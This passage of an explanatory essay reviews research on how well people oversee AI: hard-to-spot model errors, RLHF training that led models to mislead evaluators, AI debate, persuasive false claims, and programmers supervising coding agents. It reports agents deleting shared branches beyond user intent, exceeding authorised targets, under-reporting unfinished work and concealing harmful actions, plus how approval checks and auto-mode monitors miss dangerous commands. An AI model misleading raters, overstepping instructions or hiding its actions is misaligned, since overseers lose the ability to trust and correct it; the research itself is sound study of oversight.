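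Models still rarely decline to answer. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers, and it classed only 4% as giving no definite answer. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they got wrong, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%. The researchers didn't check how often models hedge when they are right, so it isn't clear whether users should treat hedging as a warning.

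Many of the errors would be hard to spot. Fable 5.2 classified 40% of the failures as near misses, such as a count that was off by one, while Carbon classified 32% that way. Seven mugs sounds as plausible as eight, so a user has to count the mugs herself to check. That takes about a minute, but someone who checks every answer gains little from using the model.

### What people and models find hard

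People were most accurate on the picture questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%). Models did best on the mathematical tasks (98%) and worst on the pictures (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse in the categories that people found easier. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

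The human scores cover all 315 prompts the researchers first considered, while the model scores cover only the 136 they kept. The percentages are therefore not directly comparable, although the five models used to write the prompts show the same broad order on all 315. The correlation also comes from prompts written to make models fail, so it may not hold for ordinary questions.

Zhou and colleagues found that their models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder. This seems to be the opposite pattern, but both can be true, because they compared easy and hard versions of the same task, such as short and long sums, while the −0.64 comes from comparing different kinds of task. For example, a person may be right to expect a model to do worse with a longer list of numbers, but wrong to expect that a model that can add up the list can also count mugs.

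In the final benchmark, prompts that all four people solved were no easier for models (89% correct) than prompts that only three solved (93%). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because four people are too few to separate easy prompts from slightly harder ones. If every prompt were equally easy and each person had a 90% chance of solving it, all four would still solve about 69% of the prompts that at least three of them solved. The actual share was 63%, so luck could explain most of the difference in how many people solved each prompt. The comparison between categories is more convincing because it rests on many more answers per category.

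If people and models fail on different tasks, they could do better together than either would alone. For example, a person could count the objects and leave the logic to the model. But the person has to know which tasks to keep. The nurses in Morey's study lost this kind of advantage by following the algorithm's misleading predictions.

### Could anyone predict these failures?

On this benchmark, testing a model on a few similar questions would have told a user little about whether it would get the next one right. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had failures on only one of the four prompts, while the model got the other three right all six times. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5% of families, close to the 77.4% expected if failures on prompts in the same family were independent. A user who has seen three correct answers about coloured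 letters has good reason to expect a fourth, and she couldn't tell from those three if the fourth were wrong.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising chess endgames. The models could code a board with movable pieces, which a novice might struggle to do, but they often filled it with impossible positions. A novice would at least have checked that the app could be used to practise chess. Mineault and colleagues expected developers to fix this failure soon, but thought that people would still find it hard to predict the next one.

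Other models' failures are a better guide. Kelly and colleagues looked at the 122 families in which at least two of the 18 models failed. In 83 of them, a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. Where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with an expected 43% if each model's failures fell on a random prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which had 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three prompts together had 11 failures in 324 attempts.

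Something about these prompts therefore makes them hard for models from different companies, even if people can't see what it is. A program trained on earlier models' failures might learn to recognise such prompts and warn the user to check the answer. Mineault and colleagues say researchers have made notable progress on systems that predict when other AI systems will succeed. But different models' failures may overlap less on ordinary questions, since every prompt in the benchmark had already made at least one earlier model fail.

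Shared failures also make it less useful to check one model's answer against another's. If two models give different wrong answers, the disagreement alerts the user, but sometimes they give the same wrong answer. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, possibly because they had learned from overlapping data. A doctor who asked a second model to confirm the first one's answer to such a question would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

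## Persuasive answers and the people who judge them

Zhou and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had led models to give plausible wrong answers instead of useless ones. Developers commonly fine-tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the chatbot's answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the chatbot until the reward model scores its answers highly. If people can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, more convincing wrong answers will also raise the score.

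Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Ten more answers right | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| No more answers right, but raters approve 60% of wrong ones | 40 | 30 | 70 |

A developer who looked only at approval would choose the third model, even though its users would accept nearly twice as many wrong answers as the second model's users would. If the raters caught every error, approval could rise only if the model got more answers right or explained its right answers better.

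### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short Python programs to solve given problems.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of similar arguments. The other was more general and learned from a public website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

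People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
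|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed the models' correctness, but evaluators' catch rate fell from about 70% to 52% for wrong programs and from 53–59% to 30–35% for wrong answers about the passages. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. To keep the joint error rate from rising, the trained models would have had to make at least a third fewer errors. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

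The drop came from answers that were harder to judge, not from reduced effort. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more believable evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' tests.

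### Did the training setup cause the effect?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the question-answering model saw only the first few hundred words of each story. In 86% to 88% of cases this was too little to work out the answer, so the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The reward models saw none of the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good.

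Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for much of the difference.

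The human evaluations were not repeated with the improved model, so nobody knows whether people would catch fewer of its errors. The original untrained model was right 52% of the time, and evaluators missed 46.7% of its errors. If the improved model was right 72% of the time, evaluators would have to miss more than 80% of its errors for more to get through than with the untrained model. Evaluators missed 70.2% of the original trained model's errors, so the improved model's errors would have to be somewhat harder to catch.

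The programming result is less affected, but the training software still cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers, but their experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect. The effect seems most likely when the model can't find the right answer and the raters can't check it, which could also happen on problems too hard for both.

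Training a model only to persuade is riskier, because it doesn't directly reward being right. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that such training can produce misaligned behaviour even when nobody asks for it, though safeguards can reduce this behaviour.

### One adviser or two debaters

More persuasive models can also help people find the truth if they argue against each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question had two possible answers. In some cases, a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In others, two AIs argued for opposite answers. All the AIs had access to the story and could quote it, and software marked which quotes were genuine.

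| Judge's help | People right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

To make the AIs more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 16 versions of each argument and had another model pick the most convincing. As persuasiveness increased, AI judges became less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with two debaters. For human judges, debate worked better than a single adviser when the AIs were highly persuasive, but the figures don't show how people's accuracy changed as persuasiveness grew.

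With one adviser that is wrong half the time,

judge's accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. A judge who accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones judges correctly 80% of the time. If a more persuasive adviser raises these rates to 95% and 50%, her accuracy falls to 72.5%. If the adviser persuades her to accept every answer, it falls to 50%. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argue well for right answers, so making them more persuasive mostly improves their arguments for wrong ones.

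In a debate, extra persuasiveness on one side can cancel extra persuasiveness on the other. Khan and colleagues rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players use, where

chance that the judge picks the right answer = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

and *D* is the rating of the debater with the right answer minus the rating of its opponent. If both gain 300 points, nothing changes. If *D* grows from 100 to 200, the judge's accuracy rises from 64% to 76%. In the experiment, *D* grew as the debaters became more persuasive.

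The debater with the right answer can show the judge what its opponent left out, such as the next line of a misleading quote. A judge with only one adviser has to find omissions by asking the right questions. Judges with an adviser most often went wrong by failing to get it to reveal the key quotes. In debates, they most often went wrong because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, which a more skilled debater could fix.

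Debate also depends on evidence that the judge can trust. Without verified quotes, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even accurate evidence can mislead, because its framing affects how people interpret it.

### Debate with newer models

In most everyday use, a person sees one model's answer and decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this resembles the single-adviser arrangement. Two experiments with newer models also favour debate for human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that every kind of judge it tested did better with debate than with one adviser. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate.

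In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to one adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the gap between the final figures could easily be due to chance. Even after a debate, people did only modestly better than guessing between the two answers.

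Debate was less dependable with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that replaced its human judges with a small, cheap model could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

A single critic may be enough if the judge checks the critic's claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved programming and logic problems, another criticised the solutions and a weaker one judged them. In three of five combinations of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

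In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the solutions much less often once there was a critic. Human judges might also check less if they think a second AI has done it for them, though Elasky and colleagues tested only AI judges.

### Persuasive methods and false claims

Training or instructing a model to be persuasive can also make its claims less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied conversations in which 19 language models tried to change the political views of 76,977 British adults. They measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale. They also used an AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

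The most effective instruction was to focus on facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. But this instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of claims that were accurate (points) |
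|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a reward model rated most persuasive (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |

When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. This pattern did not hold for companies' own chatbots, which had received different training. In one of the experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5.

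The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. They estimate that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate. That is about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9, so a listener would have to cut the share of false claims she misses by 86% to end up believing no more of them than before.

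Someone who used to believe every false claim, for example, would now have to reject 5.7 of the 6.6.

People seem to be poor at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. However, the AI's effect on people's views faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

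Other experiments tested whether the truth is easier to argue for. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. But telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

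People who know little about a subject have the least protection against persuasive false answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI was equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their initial view. False claims were less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth. Users who ask an AI about something they don't know usually start with little confidence.

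### Length, wording and stated confidence

Long answers can persuade people because they contain more claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Listeners rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. The limits changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

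Confident wording didn't explain the AI's advantage over human persuaders. The AI used fewer hedging words than they did, but also fewer words that strengthen a claim, and adjusting for both did not reduce its lead. The researchers did not vary wording separately, so it may still affect trust. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering.

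A stated confidence, such as 90%, can affect people more directly, and overstating it sometimes improves their decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments and a person's income level. Participants answered, saw advice that they thought came from an AI, and could then revise their answer. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and its original confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

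People made too little use of this advice. They changed their answer or their confidence only about half the time. On paintings, they were right 64% of the time alone and 76% after seeing the advice, which by itself was right about 90% of the time. The researchers used these data to predict how people would respond to different levels of confidence, then chose the adjustment that should make final answers most accurate. It had the form

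confidence shown = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α*A* + β)))

where *A* is the natural logarithm of the odds that the advice is right, according to its original confidence. With α at 1 and β at 0, nothing changes. With β at 1, advice with 60% confidence appears with 80%. The advice still recommends the same answer.

New participants saw either the original or the inflated confidence. Those who saw inflated confidence generally improved more, especially on paintings and cities, where the advice was best. In a British sample, inflated confidence raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. In the American and British samples combined, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

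The benefit depended on the advice being better than the participants' own judgment. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the AI was overconfident and start to discount its advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. The method also makes doubtful advice look more like reliable advice, although the fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had most to add in doubtful cases.

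### When more persuasion helps

Vodrahalli's and Khan's results are consistent once we account for the adviser's accuracy. The table uses the same judge as before. She accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones from a less persuasive adviser, and 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones from a more persuasive adviser. When she rejects an answer, she picks the only alternative.

| Adviser alone is right | Judge is right, less persuasive adviser | Judge is right, more persuasive adviser |
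|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 95% | 89.0% | 92.8% |

Persuasion makes the judge more accurate if

share of answers that are right × rise in acceptance of right answers > share that are wrong × rise in acceptance of wrong answers

Here, acceptance rises by 5 percentage points for right answers and 20 for wrong ones, so persuasion helps only if the adviser is right more than four times as often as it is wrong. Khan's adviser was wrong half the time, so persuasion did harm. Vodrahalli's was right 78% to 90% of the time, and its users had been rejecting much of its good advice. An expert who already accepts nearly every right answer can gain little from a more persuasive model, and can still be persuaded to accept more wrong answers.

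Average accuracy can also rise while safety falls. If the adviser that is right 95% of the time becomes more persuasive, then for every 100 answers the judge rejects 4.75 fewer right ones and accepts one more wrong one. That is an improvement if both mistakes are equally bad. But if the adviser is recommending drug doses, and accepting a wrong dose does more than 4.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the more persuasive adviser does more harm overall.

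## Programmers supervising coding agents

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are language models that can edit files and run commands on a computer until they have finished a task. A persuasive answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but a coding agent can do harm by itself. The programmer can fix a faulty program any time before anyone uses it, but can prevent the agent from deleting a database only by stopping the command before it runs.

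### Four ways to catch a mistake

The programmer can approve each action before it happens, interrupt the agent while it works, read its report at the end, or review the code it wrote. All four get harder as agents work longer and make fewer mistakes.

Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A programmer who reads every request sees a dangerous one about once a week. If a better agent makes only one dangerous request in 10,000, she sees one about every ten weeks, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

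A programmer who supervises an agent by interrupting it doesn't have to answer approval requests, but she does have to watch it. Like drivers of partly automated cars, she has less reason to watch when almost nothing goes wrong. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four agent sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. Even a programmer who is watching has only a moment to stop a command that deletes files.

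A coding agent's final report condenses hours of work into a few paragraphs, and the model that made any mistakes also writes the report. Reviewing the code avoids relying on this report, but longer tasks produce more code, and a reviewer who didn't write it has to work out what it does. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a study that gave students deliberately faulty AI code, about 64% said they understood their own code better than the AI's, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

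### How people supervise Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all such requests, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

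Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

In the first row, new users have had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. In the second row, new users have had around ten.

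Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly and didn't jump when a new model came out. Anthropic thinks users were gradually coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, so a better model may not be the only reason people supervise less closely.

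People also seem to supervise complex work less than simple work. When other companies built agents on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. These figures come from Claude's classification of the records, and Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none.

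### Complacency or a better use of attention?

Careful users could still approve 97% of requests. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who rejected exactly the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The approval rate may have risen from 93% to 97% because the agent made better requests or because users read them less carefully. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how many dangerous requests people catch.

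Anthropic measured this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

This looks like complacency that grows quickly. However, the testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it was about to replace these requests with an automatic check called auto mode. Programmers at work could catch a good deal more of the dangerous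 commands.

Anthropic interprets its data on experienced users more favourably, arguing that they have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when it matters. Users do look closely at some decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Rejecting a bad plan can prevent many bad actions, so plans may be a sensible place to focus attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

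The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful monitoring. Users who have turned off approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it, whereas those who approve every step can also refuse a request. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions have little to do with errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

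Each reading is probably right about a different kind of mistake. If an agent edits the wrong file, the programmer can find the change later and undo it, so there is little point in approving each edit. But a command that destroys shared data has to be stopped before it runs. Only 0.8% of the actions by other companies' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if an agent takes 200 actions, each with a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, there is an 80% chance that at least one of them is. Most irreversible actions will be harmless, but interrupting the agent afterward can't undo the harmful ones.

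The engineer who runs several sessions at once makes roughly this distinction. He uses auto mode for his own coding but goes back to reviewing each action when the agent's work affects other teams.

### When lower attention outweighs a better agent

The testers' catch rates also show how much safety could be lost if a better agent made people less attentive. If people went from catching 17% of dangerous commands to catching 5%, the share they missed would rise from 83% to 95%, a factor of 1.14. An agent that proposed 13% fewer dangerous commands would offset the whole increase.

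Careful programmers, like careful nurses, have more to lose if they start catching fewer mistakes. If a programmer went from catching 90% of dangerous commands to catching 50%, the new agent would have to propose 80% fewer of them to keep her as safe as before.

These figures assume that the number of commands stays the same. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project's code). If commands rise by the same amount, the share that is dangerous and uncaught has to fall by a fifth to keep the total number of such commands constant.

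### Replacing the person who approves

In auto mode, a second model checks risky actions before they run. It blocked 937 (89.0%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands given to the testers. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring both the model and the tester to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes can be harder to recognise. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" but hadn't mentioned overwriting the project's history. The user knows what she meant, so she could add more here than the testers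 did, provided she reads the approval request.

Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if the reviewer is more careful than the testers were.

Records of real use show the same pattern as the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. We also can't infer from flagged sessions how often harm occurs in ordinary ones.

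### Deleted branches

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same program, and programmers keep some on their own computers and others on a shared server. The agent deleted the branches on the server that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

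The user was nominally in control, since they had given the instruction and could have interrupted the agent. Anthropic doesn't report how much work was lost, or whether anyone approved the deletion or had turned approval off, so the accident doesn't prove that the user was inattentive.

The case shows how a competent agent can do damage without making a technical error. The command worked, and it resembled what the user had asked for. A user asked to approve it might have recognised their own instruction and clicked yes without noticing that the command applied to the shared server. Anthropic describes the agent as "overeager" because it took more initiative than the user intended. A weaker agent might have failed to put the command together or deleted the wrong branches by accident. We can't tell from one case which would be more common.

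### Learning to read code that an AI wrote

If programmers stop approving individual actions, they depend more on reviewing the finished code, which requires understanding it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them. Unlike the colonoscopy studies, which examined whether experienced doctors lose skills they already have, this experiment is about skills that people have yet to learn.

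The researchers recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several processes at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Programmers who had used the AI averaged 50%, and those who had not averaged 67% (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and the researchers think this is how they learned.

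The results also varied with how people used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote code, then they asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| They asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| They began alone, then left more and more to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
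| They had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Participants who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as people without AI and took no longer. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable or curious ones may simply have asked better questions. These groups are also tiny. The overall comparison is sound, but it covers only one library and a quiz taken minutes later. Nobody checked whether the lower scorers would miss more errors when supervising an agent. An agent does more of the work than a chat assistant, so its users probably get less practice unless they make an effort to study the result.

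*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments repeatedly find better performance with AI but no gain, or a loss, in what people can do afterwards without it. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding skills at scale. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Those who showed stronger signs of using AI in place of practice tended to improve more slowly. Users who had made it onto teams for elite contests did not show this pattern, perhaps because they used AI to add to their practice. The study is observational, so loss of interest might explain both the AI use and the slower improvement.

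### Bugs that reviewers miss

A program can seem to work and still contain a serious fault. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novices built an application, some with unrestricted AI help. The researchers then removed an instruction that makes the program wait for data and the code that undoes a change if something fails. The application still appeared to work under ideal conditions.

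Novices who had used AI without restrictions tended to look for the fault in the buttons and other visible parts of the application instead of in the code that fetched the data, where the fault was. The AI's code had worked immediately, so they had never needed to learn how it fetched the data. A better model would produce working code on the first try more often and give beginners even fewer occasions to learn. Experienced programmers could draw on what they had learned from older projects, as did the operators Bainbridge described in automated plants.

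*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the software analytics firm Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams at companies. Individual developers got more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than their output.

Bugs per developer could rise simply because each developer produces more code. A rise in incidents per pull request is more worrying because that measure accounts for the number of changes. However, pull requests may have become larger, and the firms may have changed in other ways as they adopted AI. Longer reviews also suggest that reviewers were trying to keep up rather than approving changes without careful checks. The data don't separate better models from worse ones, so they can't show whether an upgrade raised or lowered the number of incidents.

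### METR's trial of experienced developers

Programmers can also misjudge what AI does for them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

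| Effect of AI on the time a task takes | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers were slower with AI but still believed afterwards that it had sped them up. A developer who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. She also doesn't see the bugs she has missed, at least until they cause trouble. People may therefore misjudge how well they supervise for the same reason, though the trial didn't test this.

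These developers did check the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The pull requests seemed to be of similar quality with and without AI. The AI was often wrong, but people who knew their projects well apparently kept its mistakes out. A better model would save them much of the review and cleanup time, but it is unknown whether they would still catch the same share of its mistakes.

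The measured slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less, although both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers kept some tasks out of the experiment for this reason. Some also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made task times hard to measure.

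METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers for how much more valuable their work had become were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One possible reason is that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could see the public results of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

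AI therefore probably makes many programmers faster now, but their own impressions are a poor measure of how much. An employer who wants to know whether programmers are catching an agent's errors would also do better to plant errors, as Anthropic did, than to ask the programmers.

### Relying on the agent's report

Someone who leaves an agent alone for hours relies heavily on what it reports at the end. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue other work while it waits. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. This saves time, but the user has to find out later which assumptions the agent made.

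OpenAI's newer models have become better at staying within their instructions. OpenAI reports that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks and no production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. These figures don't measure how well the models reported what they did.

Poorer reporting can outweigh an improvement in the work. Suppose an old agent leaves part of the job undone in 10 tasks out of 100 and reports it in nine of them. A new agent leaves part undone in four tasks out of 100 and reports it in two of them. If the programmer relies on the reports, she misses one unfinished task with the old agent and two with the new one.

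Some agents may also hide what they did. In its survey of technical workers, METR collected accounts of AIs that took harmful actions and tried to conceal the evidence. METR didn't have the capacity to analyse these accounts, so it isn't clear how common this is or whether better models do it less.

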